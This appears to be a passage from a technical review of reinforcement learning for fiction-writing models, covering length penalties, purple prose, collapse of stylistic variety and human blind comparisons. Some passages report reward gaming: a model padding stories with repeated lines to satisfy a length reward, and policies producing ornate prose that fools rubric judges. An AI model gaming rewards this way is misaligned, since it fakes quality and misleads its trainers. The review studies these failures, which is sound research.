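For a 2,000-word request, the system accepts anything from 1,650 to 2,600 words. A 2,000-word draft that earns half the maximum quality score gets a reward of 0.5. A 1,000-word draft loses 0.315 to the length penalty, and the factor then multiplies the remainder by 0.71, so even a perfect quality score would earn it only 0.48. A mediocre story of the requested length therefore gets a slightly higher reward than an excellent one half as long, even if the idea only needed 1,000 words.

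The formula has two odd effects. If a draft's penalties exceed its quality score, its reward is negative, and the factor brings that reward closer to zero when the draft is short. The factor as printed also has no upper limit, so a 2,600-word draft, which gets no length penalty, earns 14% more reward than a 2,000-word draft with the same marks. The finished model doesn't seem to have learned to write longer for the extra reward, since its stories ran 9% over the target on the shortest requests and fell short of it on all the others.

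Rajendhran and colleagues chose a gentle curve because a dominant length penalty often destabilized training. Wei and colleagues had a similar concern and capped their penalty at 5 points, so that a few drafts of extreme length couldn't overwhelm the update. Their penalty for a long piece is

$$-\min\big(\lambda \max(0,\ \theta - L),\ 5\big)$$

where *L* is the draft's length, θ is the minimum and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. Once a draft reaches the cap, making it shorter still costs nothing more. GRPO's subtraction of the group mean adds a further limitation. If every draft in a group has reached the cap, each loses 5 points, the losses cancel out, and the policy learns nothing about length from that group. The penalty can stop a policy from drifting while some of its drafts are still long enough, but it can't rescue a policy whose drafts have all collapsed.

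A length target is easier to set when the model is rewriting an existing story. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to adapt passages from novels to particular readers' tastes, and its reward includes a penalty for versions less than 0.7 or more than 1.3 times as long as the original. An open request for a story has no original to compare against. When a prompt in POLARIS doesn't specify a length, the system uses the length of the human story that the team derived the prompt from, but a company training on its users' requests would have no such story.

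Extra words aren't always padding either. In a pilot study by Cui and colleagues, ten people rated passages from eight books, along with two kinds of rewrite of those passages. Average satisfaction was 3.43 for the originals, 3.51 for versions with a new style and 4.27 for versions with richer scenes, emotions and interactions between characters. A strict length limit might have cut some of what these readers enjoyed. The study is small and its rewrites were tailored to a reader, so it doesn't show that readers in general want more detail.

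Another remedy is to balance the judge's training pairs for length, as LitBench did. This teaches the judge that length alone doesn't predict which story readers prefer, without adding terms to the training reward. But it also discards data, including some real preferences, since readers may choose a longer story because more happens in it. The pairs are also balanced only on average, so a judge could still learn that longer is better for adventures and shorter is better for jokes, and apply either rule too widely.

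Rewarding length may encourage a model to pad its stories with repetition. LongWriter-Zero was trained with a separate length reward and prompts that asked for more than 10,000 words. When Rajendhran and colleagues asked it for 2,000 to 3,000 words, half of its stories were almost 11,000 words or longer. Across all their prompts, 58% of the non-blank lines in a typical story were exact copies of earlier lines. They attribute the model's low score to several factors, including prompts unlike those in its training, so the length reward may not be the only cause. But copying lines is the easiest way to make a story longer, and a length reward counts copied lines the same as new ones. POLARIS has a separate penalty for repetition.

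### How a reward can produce purple prose

An earlier version of the POLARIS rubric had no penalty for overwrought language. Rajendhran and colleagues report that models optimized for the rubric's strengths "produced systematically purple prose", and they added the penalty in response. They don't give figures for those early models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

None of the strengths in the rubric asks for ornament. The final version gives up to 15 points for a distinctive voice and up to 20 for concrete scenes, with top marks for sensory detail "layered across multiple senses". These are sensible things to want from fiction. The trouble is that a judge can mistake ornament for either of them, as in this invented pair of sentences from the end of the lighthouse story:

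- He switched off the lamp and went down to make tea.
- He stilled the lamp's ancient golden heartbeat and descended, step by mournful step, into the velvet hush of an unremembered dawn.

A judge asked about voice, atmosphere and sensory detail can praise the second sentence for its metaphor, color, texture and mood, even though it calls the dawn "unremembered" before anyone could have forgotten it. The first sentence offers almost nothing to praise on its own. But if the keeper has spent 20 pages dreading this moment, the sentence about him going down to make tea could be the best in the story. To see that, the judge has to remember those pages and notice what the writer left out.

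A judge can see ornament in each sentence but must read the whole story to assess plot and restraint. The POLARIS rubric may have unintentionally increased this difference by requiring the judge to support its marks with one or two quotations of at most 12 words each. A striking simile fits within that limit, but a quotation that short can't show that an ending follows from a choice made in the first scene.

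The way the policy learns probably adds to the problem. A habit such as attaching a simile to each gesture works for any prompt, so updates from thousands of different stories all reinforce it. A good ending for the lighthouse story is of little use in a story about a divorce, so the policy has to learn something much more general about endings, from rewards that aren't tied to any particular part of the draft. Both halves of this explanation are inferences from how the training works, and no experiment has isolated them.

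### What the penalty for ornament changed

The new penalty takes off up to 20 points, and no other penalty in the rubric takes off more. It covers strained metaphors and sentences that sound literary but mean nothing, such as "his thoughts moved like the silence of forgotten umbrellas". It also covers prose with constant comparisons, even if each one is good. The rubric suggests checking whether they make the reader want to skim.

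EQ-Bench Longform includes criteria for purple prose and forced metaphor, which GPT-5.4 scored before and after training. Scores ranged from 0 to 20, with higher scores for worse faults.

| Fault | Before training | After POLARIS training | GPT-5.4's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Amateurish writing | 11.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
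| Telling instead of showing | 13.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

The first four faults fell by between 4.4 and 6.3 points, but the two kinds of ornament fell by only about one point each. The untrained model was already extremely ornate, so POLARIS training didn't create the problem in this case, but it did little to solve it. The team didn't train a version of the final system without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown. Without it, ornament might have risen to 18 or stayed where it was.

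Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that ornate prose may be one of the base model's stylistic habits, which light training corrects less readily than drafting faults. A more specific reason is that, under GRPO, the penalty has no effect on the drafts' advantages if all five are equally overwrought. A fault that appears in only some drafts, such as a scene of wooden dialogue, is much easier to train away. The human story in each group could still help if it is plainer than the drafts.

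A stronger penalty would have drawbacks. A rule against sustained figurative language makes it harder for a model to learn a style built on dense imagery, such as Angela Carter's. The rubric exempts rich prose that varies in density, but the judge decides what qualifies. Prose can also be bad without being ornate. The broken model trained only by imitation scored 2.1 for purple prose, far better than GPT-5.4, but only 1.4 out of 20 for plot.

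Two professional editors or freelance writers read some of the trained model's work for the POLARIS team, without knowing which model had written it. They often praised its ambition and flavor but found the language too heavy and too insistent. One request was for a King Arthur-style quest about doing the dishes, written at middle-school level. The story opens on wet flagstones that reflect "the bruised purple of a dying twilight". One reader called it excellent and gave it 5 out of 5, while the other gave it 2 and complained that the metaphors often didn't match the action.

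Model judges can miss confusion that readers notice. The benchmark's judge gave full marks for clarity and coherence to a ghost story that began by explaining that rooms must now be measured "in latency". The two readers gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for coherence, and one of them called it "just bizarre". The judge gave a wedding speech 95 out of 100, while one reader found mismatched metaphors in it and gave it 2 out of 5, and the other gave it 5. The team selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

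All of this evidence comes from a system whose judge reads one draft at a time. Seeing a restrained draft beside an overwrought one might help a pairwise judge spot the excess, or it might make the restrained draft look thin. Jia and colleagues measured length and self-explanation but not ornament, and the examples they print suggest that ornament doesn't fall along with length. Writing-R1's poem for the cat is shorter than the four versions by its scalar-trained rival, but it is just as ornate. In translation, time flows into a river at the writer's fingertips, the cat is the gentlest constant in the writer's world, and its purring mends tired dreams at night.

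## Loss of variety in style and plot

In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the snapshot that the gold judge rated highest opened with the same line, even though they were written for many different prompts. The policy and its verdict-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the run ranked fifth of the 16 in the study.

A pairwise judge can't detect this loss of variety because it compares only two drafts for one prompt at a time. It can't penalize an opening line for appearing in a thousand other stories. Once both drafts in a pair open with that line, the line can't affect the verdict, and nothing in the training removes it. A detailed rubric doesn't solve the problem either. The POLARIS rubric subtracts points for predictable plots, but its judge reads one story at a time, so it can't detect when the policy has used the same plot for the last fifty prompts.

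The judge's written reasons made only a limited difference. Repeated lines were more common under the verdict-only judge than under the reasoning judge of the same size, but Raychev and colleagues found that style converged under both.

### How a 60% preference takes over

A judge doesn't need a strong or mistaken preference to cause this. Suppose a policy writes equally well in two styles, A and B, and the judge prefers A 60% of the time when it compares one with the other. When both drafts are in the same style, each wins half the time. Let *p* be the share of the policy's drafts in style A. Under BRPO, a draft that beats a random draft from the policy with probability *w* has an expected advantage of 2*w* − 1, which gives

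$$\text{advantage of A} = 0.2\,(1-p), \qquad \text{advantage of B} = -0.2\,p$$

The gap between them is 0.2 for any *p*. As A spreads, its advantage shrinks because more of its opponents are also in style A. But B's advantage falls just as fast, so the mixture never settles at 60 to 40.

Without a KL penalty, A's share grows towards 100%. If each round of training adds a tenth of the gap to the log-odds of A, a policy that starts with equal shares reaches odds of about 7 to 1 after 100 rounds and 99 to 1 after 230.

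A KL penalty of strength β stops the growth at the point where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{0.2/\beta}$$

Here *p*₀ is A's share in the starting model. If the shares start equal and β is 0.05, the odds settle at *e*⁴, about 55 to 1, so 98% of the stories are in style A. The table shows A's final share for other values.

| β | Judge prefers A 55% of the time | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
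| 0.5 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The policy would end up at the judge's 60 to 40 split only if β were about 0.5, more than ten times the value used for DeepSeekMath.

The calculation assumes that the two styles differ in nothing else that affects the judge's choice, that the judge's preference is the same for every prompt, and that the policy can change style without writing worse. It also assumes that training uses the advantages without rescaling them and continues until the shares settle. None of these assumptions holds in real training. For example, a judge that preferred A for ghost stories and B for comedies would train the policy to write both, and a short run would end well before the shares settled.

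The example assumes that the judge picks A 60% of the time, as a random reader would. A judge model that has learned that most readers prefer A may instead pick A every time, which would raise the gap from 0.2 to 1 and worsen the loss of variety.

Scalar rewards have the same problem. A scalar model fitted to these 60 to 40 choices with the Bradley–Terry formula would score A about 0.41 higher than B. Maximizing that score with β at 0.05 gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favor of A. Online DPO, which produced the repeated opening line, also turns a steady preference into near-certainty. Its loss on such pairs is lowest when β times the margin equals 0.41, so with Raychev and colleagues' usual β of 0.02, the odds would eventually pass 600 million to 1. Their runs were too short to come close to those odds, but nothing in the loss would have kept the policy producing a mixture.

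### Measuring sameness

A model can repeat itself across many answers to one prompt, reuse the same material for different prompts, or write what other models write, and each of these problems needs its own measurement.

To measure repetition among responses to the same prompt, researchers usually turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and average the similarity over all pairs. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Between responses from different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, which suggests that switching models won't bring a user much variety. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

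Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request are bound to look similar because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers they selected for expressing different ideas, 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. But without human answers to the same requests, we can't tell how much of that repetition is specific to models.

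Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, measured the average distance between stories written for the same prompt. It was 0.297 for stories that people had posted on Reddit and 0.125 for stories by Llama-3.1-8B, so the model's stories varied about 42% as much as the human ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because it compares one writer with many, but it is the right comparison for a service that replaces many writers with one model.

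Another approach sorts the texts into categories and calculates the effective number of categories,

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

where *p*_k is the share of texts in category *k*. Two equally common styles give 2. In the worked example, the effective number falls from 2 to 1.09 when A's share reaches 98%.

This measure depends heavily on how one counts. Jiang and colleagues used metaphors about time as their main example and described the responses as forming two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% included a river and 13.6% a weaver. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but some models had given several metaphors in one response. Among responses that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

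Repetition is easier to see across prompts, since different prompts give a model no reason to use the same words. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four models using five prompts. Eleven words occurred in 88.3% of the stories, and the models differed little. The words included "lighthouse", the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and professions such as clockmaker and librarian.

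Counting words can miss a repeated plot. *Echoes in AI* (2025) discusses 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for a very short story by Kafka. A word count shows how often a bakery appears in them, but two continuations can have the same plot without sharing any unusual words. An embedding of a whole story may not separate plot from setting and tone. These measures therefore give better evidence about style than about plot.

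### What earlier training had already removed

Most policies have lost some variety before a pairwise judge reads their drafts. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four successive versions of OLMo, an open 32-billion-parameter model. The first was trained only to continue text. The others successively added supervised training on example answers, DPO on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued the same 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, five times from each starting point.

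| Version | Variation in style across stories (human writers = 1) | Variation among continuations of one opening (base model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 1 |
| Supervised training | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.37–0.43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.37–0.43 |

Most of the loss of variety across stories occurred during supervised training. Some of that loss was welcome, because the base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers' did. Some may also come from a change in how the team prompted the model. Within a single opening, most of the loss occurred during DPO, the stage that learns from preferences. DPO also reduced variation across stories from slightly below the human level to about half of it. The last stage, which used no preference between drafts, changed little.

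The plots flattened as well. Human writers alternate between staying on a subject and jumping to a new one, and by the end of training the model's jumps were 22% less uneven than theirs. About 20% of sentences in the human continuations contained conflict, compared with 47% in the base model's and 7.5% in the final model's. The final model also continued *New Yorker* stories and amateur web fiction in almost the same style, although the originals were written in very different styles. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they found the continuations flat.

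Why would preference data do this? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame what they call typicality bias: people who compare texts tend to favour familiar wording. They model the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \varepsilon$$

where *r*_true is the response's real merit, π₀ is the base model, whose probabilities stand in for how typical a text is, and ε is noise. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct and checked whether the more probable one got a higher mark for helpfulness. It tended to. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of 0.07.

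Training on this reward with a KL penalty leads to the policy

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose the base model would answer a request with a ghost story 60% of the time, a story in letters 30% and a comedy 10%, and all three are equally good. With γ at 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ at 5, the ghost story takes 97%. Typicality breaks the tie, and a KL penalty can't restore the balance because it pulls the policy back towards a base model that already leans the same way. (The estimates of α come from probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so 0.57 can't simply go into it.)

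The account is plausible for chatbot answers, which the estimates are based on, but less certain for fiction. The Reddit votes in LitBench often favoured stories with an unexpected twist, which suggests that some readers reward surprise. Hamilton and Mimno's stock words are also rare in published literature and in the text that base models learn from, so a bias towards what the base model finds probable would make words such as Elias less common. The words do appear in preference data that current models probably share, so their overuse seems to come from unusual patterns in a small dataset, which training then amplified.

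The choice of data affected variety in other work too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared related versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of training methods with different data, and found that variety fell by different amounts and at different stages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' output can also be more varied than the texts it is meant to match, and that supervised training can correct both too little and too much variety.

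Pairwise rewards probably didn't cause the general narrowing, which appears in models trained without them and which scalar rewards would also produce. They are more likely to explain the near-universal opening line, but Raychev and colleagues give no comparable figure for the policy before training, and they trained no policy with a scalar reward. No one seems to have run a fair test, which would train two copies of one base model on the same preferences, one with each kind of reward, and count repeated openings, names and plots throughout training.

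### Training for variety

The worked example suggests what a remedy has to do. The trouble there was a gap that stayed at 0.2 however common A became. Suppose each draft also earns a bonus of *c* times the share of the policy's drafts in the other style. The gap becomes

$$0.2 + c\,(1 - 2p)$$

which reaches zero when *p* is 0.5 + 0.1/*c*. With *c* at 1, the mixture settles at 60 to 40, the judge's own split. With *c* at 0.5 it settles at 70 to 30, and with *c* at 0.2 or less, A takes over anyway. Unlike a KL penalty, the bonus responds to what the policy is writing now and gets stronger as a style becomes rarer.

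Several methods apply a version of this idea to preference pairs. In 2025, Chung and colleagues proposed Diversified DPO (DDPO), which adds a term to the DPO loss that gives a pair more weight when its winner is unlike the other responses to the same prompt. The policy therefore learns more from an unusual good draft than from a typical good one. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two related methods. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) selects responses that are both rare and good when the pairs are chosen, and CrPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

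DPWriter (2026) varies the plan instead, an approach that Rajendhran and colleagues describe as encouraging diverse planning during reinforcement learning. Plot is largely settled before the first sentence, so four drafts from one outline may differ in their similes and still end with the same drowned brother. Starting from four outlines gives the judge different stories to compare. The judge can still prefer the same kind of outline every time, so using several outlines adds variety during training but doesn't ensure that the trained model keeps any of it.

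The simplest way to preserve variety in reinforcement learning is to combine a quality score with a score for how much a draft differs from the rest of its group. The method of combining them matters, as three invented drafts show.

| Draft | Quality | Difference from the group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and familiar | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Decent and unusual | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
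| Gibberish | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Adding the scores gives gibberish almost the same total as the best draft, because gibberish differs most from a normal story. Multiplying them ranks the gibberish last, but it also ranks the decent draft well above the polished one. A designer who multiplies the scores therefore has to accept some loss of quality, the size of which depends on how the two scores are scaled.

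In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's method, DivLM, a draft earns a bonus for variety only if it passes at least two of three checks: that it follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no commentary. A language model labels each of the ten drafts in a group with one of nine genres, one of three tones and one of three narrative styles. The bonus is highest when the labels are spread evenly and the drafts share no names. Before this stage, they trained the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then added back 60% of the difference between the original base model and its instruction-trained version. Adding back the full difference limited how much more varied the model could become, while with 40% or less it could not keep passing the quality checks.

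One study compared DivLM with DDPO and Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), all on Llama-3.1-8B. People also rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5 for quality and variety.

| Model | Quality checks passed | Share of genres, tones and styles covered | Quality, rated by people | Variety, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92% | 45% | – | – |
| DDPO | 53% | 62% | 1.79 | 2.95 |
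| DQO | 98% | 45% | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DivLM | 99% | 67% | 4.02 | 3.87 |

DDPO gained variety, but only 1.7% of its stories passed the check for an ending. DQO kept its quality but gained almost no variety. DivLM improved on both counts, but its developers ran all the tests on their own data, and the other methods might do better with different settings. People didn't rate the untrained model, so the ratings can't show how much DivLM reduced quality. A dull story can also pass DivLM's checks, which only require it to follow the prompt, have an ending and contain no commentary.

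When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced their labels with distance between embeddings, the embeddings moved apart, but the policy's tones and narrative styles remained nearly as uniform as before training. Labels avoid this problem, but an even spread over nine genres is a strange target when the prompt asks for a ghost story. All of these scores also compare drafts only within a single prompt, so a policy with ten opening lines could use a different one for each draft in a group, receive the full bonus, and use the same ten for the next prompt.

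Some methods address the loss of variety without changing the reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit tokens that each trigger a different mode of answering, so that styles need not compete for the same request. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a trained model to insert passages written in the freer style of a base model. Annotators found its stories more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

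Users can also recover some variety by asking for it. *Verbalized Sampling* has the model write five responses with a probability for each, which raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that when models listed answers to simple questions, this prompt did no better overall than asking for many answers at once, and it did worse with GPT-4o. These prompts work only because training has made other styles improbable but has not removed them.

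### One reader and a whole readership

The loss of variety may not matter to someone who asks for one story and reads it. That reader never sees the other stories with the same opening, and a good line is no worse for having been used elsewhere. In the worked example, uniformity even looks sensible. If 60% of readers prefer style A and the model has no information about who is asking, always writing A gives 60% of readers the style they prefer. Writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives only 52% of them the style they prefer. The pairwise reward pushes the policy towards always writing the style most likely to suit an unknown reader.

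The argument is weaker when a reader asks for more than one draft. With a 60 to 40 mixture, a reader who requests five drafts has a 92% chance of getting at least one in style B. After training with β at 0.05, the chance falls to about 9%. Many people use models this way. Of the requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, 15.2% involved brainstorming, where a user wants several different ideas and immediately notices if they are all the same. *Echoes in AI* describes teachers who find a single machine-written assignment compelling but are deflated by reading the whole pile.

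The 40% of readers who prefer B always lose out. A judge trained on majority choices may not even capture their preference. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each response in a large sample, and found that reward models and language model judges matched the ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the responses were of similar overall quality.

Help from a language model also made people's stories more alike in an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024). Each writer still had good reason to accept the help, because it raised the ratings of individual stories. A reward based on one pair of drafts at a time can't measure this loss of variety, because the loss occurs across the whole collection.

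The best single guess is also no longer the best choice once the model has information about the reader. A service that learned which style each reader preferred could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, and satisfy everyone, as long as its model could still write B.

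## What human readers prefer in blind comparisons

Most tests of trained writing models use other models to score the texts. A few teams have also had people judge them, usually by choosing the better of two texts for the same prompt. The table gives the results for which the teams published wins, ties and losses. The last column counts each tie as half a win, which makes the studies easier to compare.

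| Trained model and its opponent | Prompts | Won | Tied | Lost | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1, supervised starting model | 166 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 7.8% | 60.2% |
| Writing-R1, scalar-reward version | 166 | 16.9% | 72.3% | 10.8% | 53.0% |
| RLCS, supervised starting model | 300 | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| RLCS, GRPO with a scalar reward | 300 | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 73.0% |
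| RLCS, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% | 66.9% |
| POLARIS, untrained 9B model | 20 | 57.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 67.5% |
| POLARIS, Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 35.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 51.2% |

In the POLARIS comparisons, Rajendhran and colleagues hid the models' identities from the readers. The Writing-R1 and RLCS results don't include a description of the readers or of any attempt to hide which model wrote each text, so we can't assume those comparisons were blind.

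### Writing-R1 and the sign test

On 166 prompts, readers judged Writing-R1 better than its supervised starting model 47 times, about the same 106 times and worse 13 times. Against the version that Jia and colleagues trained with GRPO and a scalar reward, it won 28 times, tied 120 times and lost 18 times.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such a split. It ignores the ties and treats each remaining verdict as a coin toss, which is what the verdicts would amount to if the two models were equally good. With *n* verdicts, of which the losing side won *m*, the probability of a split at least this lopsided is

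$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

For the 47 to 13 result, *p* is about 0.00001, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. For the 28 to 18 result, *p* is about 0.18, which means two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. Writing-R1 would have needed to win 31 of those 46 decided comparisons to bring *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05.

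The readers' verdicts therefore support reinforcement learning with the pairwise judge over no further training, but they leave open whether it beats a scalar reward. Excluding ties, its true share of wins against the scalar reward could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. If the true share is 61%, as in the sample, and ties stay as common, a study would need about 600 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage.

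Readers' verdicts fit the company's in-house scorer better than they fit WritingBench. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the in-house scores imply that Writing-R1 would win 65% of comparisons with its starting model and 56% with the scalar-reward version. Its actual win rates with readers were 60% and 53%. WritingBench scored the scalar-reward version slightly higher than Writing-R1. These results give some support to the in-house scorer, but only for one company's kind of request.

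Both comparisons cover Writing-R1 but not Writing-Zero, the model trained without any supervised examples, so they don't show whether readers would agree with Writing-Zero's large lead on the in-house test.

### RLCS and the choice of judge

Readers were much more decisive about RLCS, the story-continuation system that Li and colleagues trained. When readers compared its continuations with those of other models on 300 new prompts, they declared a tie in only 10% to 16% of cases. Long continuations probably differ from each other more obviously than photo captions and farewell cards do.

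RLCS's 59.1% win rate over Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't measure what the reward contributed, because RLCS also had preparation that Gemini lacked. Li and colleagues started with a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They then trained it on roughly 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each paired with a background, an outline and character profiles, the same kind of input as in the test.

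A rough estimate from the other rows, assuming readers' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, is that the supervised starting model would win about 37% of comparisons with Gemini and the model trained by ordinary GRPO with a scalar reward would win about 43%. RLCS won 67%, counting ties as half. On this estimate, reinforcement learning with the generative judge turned a model that loses to Gemini into one that beats it.

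RLCS's 62.7% win rate over an otherwise identical system with a scalar judge, mentioned earlier, is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even with no ties and only one verdict per prompt, that rate would mean about 188 wins and 112 losses.

Readers in Jia and colleagues' study did not show such a clear preference for the model trained with the generative judge. The judges' accuracy could explain the difference, since the scalar model was more accurate than the generative judge in Jia and colleagues' tests but less accurate in Li and colleagues'.

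The number of verdicts is uncertain, however. The percentages for the three main comparisons can't come from 300 single verdicts, since 72.4% of 300 is 217.2, which isn't a whole number. Several people may have judged some of the same pairs, in which case their verdicts aren't independent and the results are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent verdicts. The team also says it collected ratings from 1 to 12 for coherence, creativity and engagement but doesn't publish them, so readers' reasons for preferring RLCS remain unknown.

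### Two paid readers of POLARIS

The POLARIS study is the smallest in the table and by far the best documented. Rajendhran and colleagues recruited four people through the freelance site Upwork and chose two of them based on their practice items and the quality of their written comments. Both were native English speakers in the United States with experience in copyediting or freelance writing. Each read 60 texts, written by three models for the same 20 prompts.

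The readers scored each text from 1 to 5 on its own. The team thought that holding two long pieces in mind at once would be too demanding, and derived the wins and losses from the scores afterwards. (So the best human study of a trained fiction writer used the kind of absolute marks that supporters of pairwise judging distrust.)

POLARIS won 23 comparisons with its untrained starting model, tied 8 and lost 9. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 67.5%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 80%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times as large, the win rate was 51.2%, with an interval from 41% to 61%.

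Despite that near-tie, the larger model tended to score higher for coherence, prose craft and showing rather than telling, while POLARIS tended to score higher for voice, depth and following the prompt. The readers complained of contradictory details, confusing transitions and heavy language. One wrote of a story about a hacker's first date that good writing "doesn't save the logical incoherence throughout the story".

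Twelve of the 20 prompts came from LongBench-Write, which isn't limited to fiction. Both readers gave 5 out of 5 to the background section for a research paper about an online supermarket, and one said they learned from it and enjoyed it. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from better explanation, which wouldn't help a reader of novels.

### Gains without a pairwise judge

Readers in the POLARIS study preferred its model, which was trained with a judge that scores one draft at a time. *RLMR* used a scalar reward and checks on the prompt's constraints, and reports a 72.75% win rate in pairwise comparisons by experts. So readers can prefer a trained model even when its training didn't use a pairwise judge.

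A win rate depends on the opponent. In the automated version of the same test, Claude 4 Opus compared the models' texts with reference answers. Experts had chosen each reference, without knowing the source, as the best of six answers by leading commercial models. Training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's win rate against these references from 3.93% to 11.56%. The trained model won nearly three times as often as before, but it still lost or tied in almost nine comparisons out of ten.

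Lei and colleagues had annotators compare their Writing-RL models with the strongest supervised alternatives on 100 instructions drawn from their benchmarks, and they report that the Writing-RL models won more often than they lost. The comparison tested writing in general, since two of the three benchmarks include business, legal and academic tasks.

In Fein and colleagues' online study, described earlier, crowd workers agreed with the judge's preference only 56.4% of the time. The team didn't train a policy for this study, but choosing the best of many drafts also optimizes against a judge. The small margin shows that much of a judge's apparent gain can disappear when ordinary readers compare the stories.

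### Which readers count

A human preference rate is an average over the readers who took part, so it can change with the mix of readers even when the stories stay the same. Suppose 65% of lay readers and 35% of experts prefer a trained model to its predecessor. A panel with four lay readers for every expert would prefer the trained model 59% of the time, while a panel with four experts for every lay reader would prefer it 41% of the time.

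In *The Reader Is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and modeled each reader's preferences from measurable features of the texts. The readers fell into two broad groups. One group, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone. The researchers argue that this split explains much of the conflict between studies that find machine fiction better than human writing and studies that find it worse.

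Their finding matters for training because a judge learns the preferences of the people who labeled its training data. A good result with similar readers would show that the training had worked, but not how other readers would respond.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) shows the sharpest contrast between experts and lay readers. Three commercial assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. A total of 159 experts and lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

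In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), experts preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time when the AI assistants worked from prompts and examples. Lay readers did not share the experts' dislike of the machine passages. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's passages 62% of the time.

These experiments don't test training with a writing judge. The companies behind all three assistants use reinforcement learning in their general training, but the fine-tuning that changed the experts' minds was supervised learning on books, with no judge comparing drafts. The largest known change in expert opinion of machine prose therefore came from imitation, the method that badly damaged POLARIS's small model. But ChatGPT was imitating one author at a time in short passages, while the POLARIS model had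 to learn to write complete stories from the work of 431 authors.

Expert readers preferred the fine-tuned passages when they didn't know the source, so they weren't objecting to machine authorship itself. According to the 2025 paper, their preference changed because fine-tuning removed stylistic habits such as frequent clichés. A reward model trained on these experts' judgments might penalize the same habits, while one trained on the lay readers' judgments would be less likely to.

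### Judges and readers on the same texts

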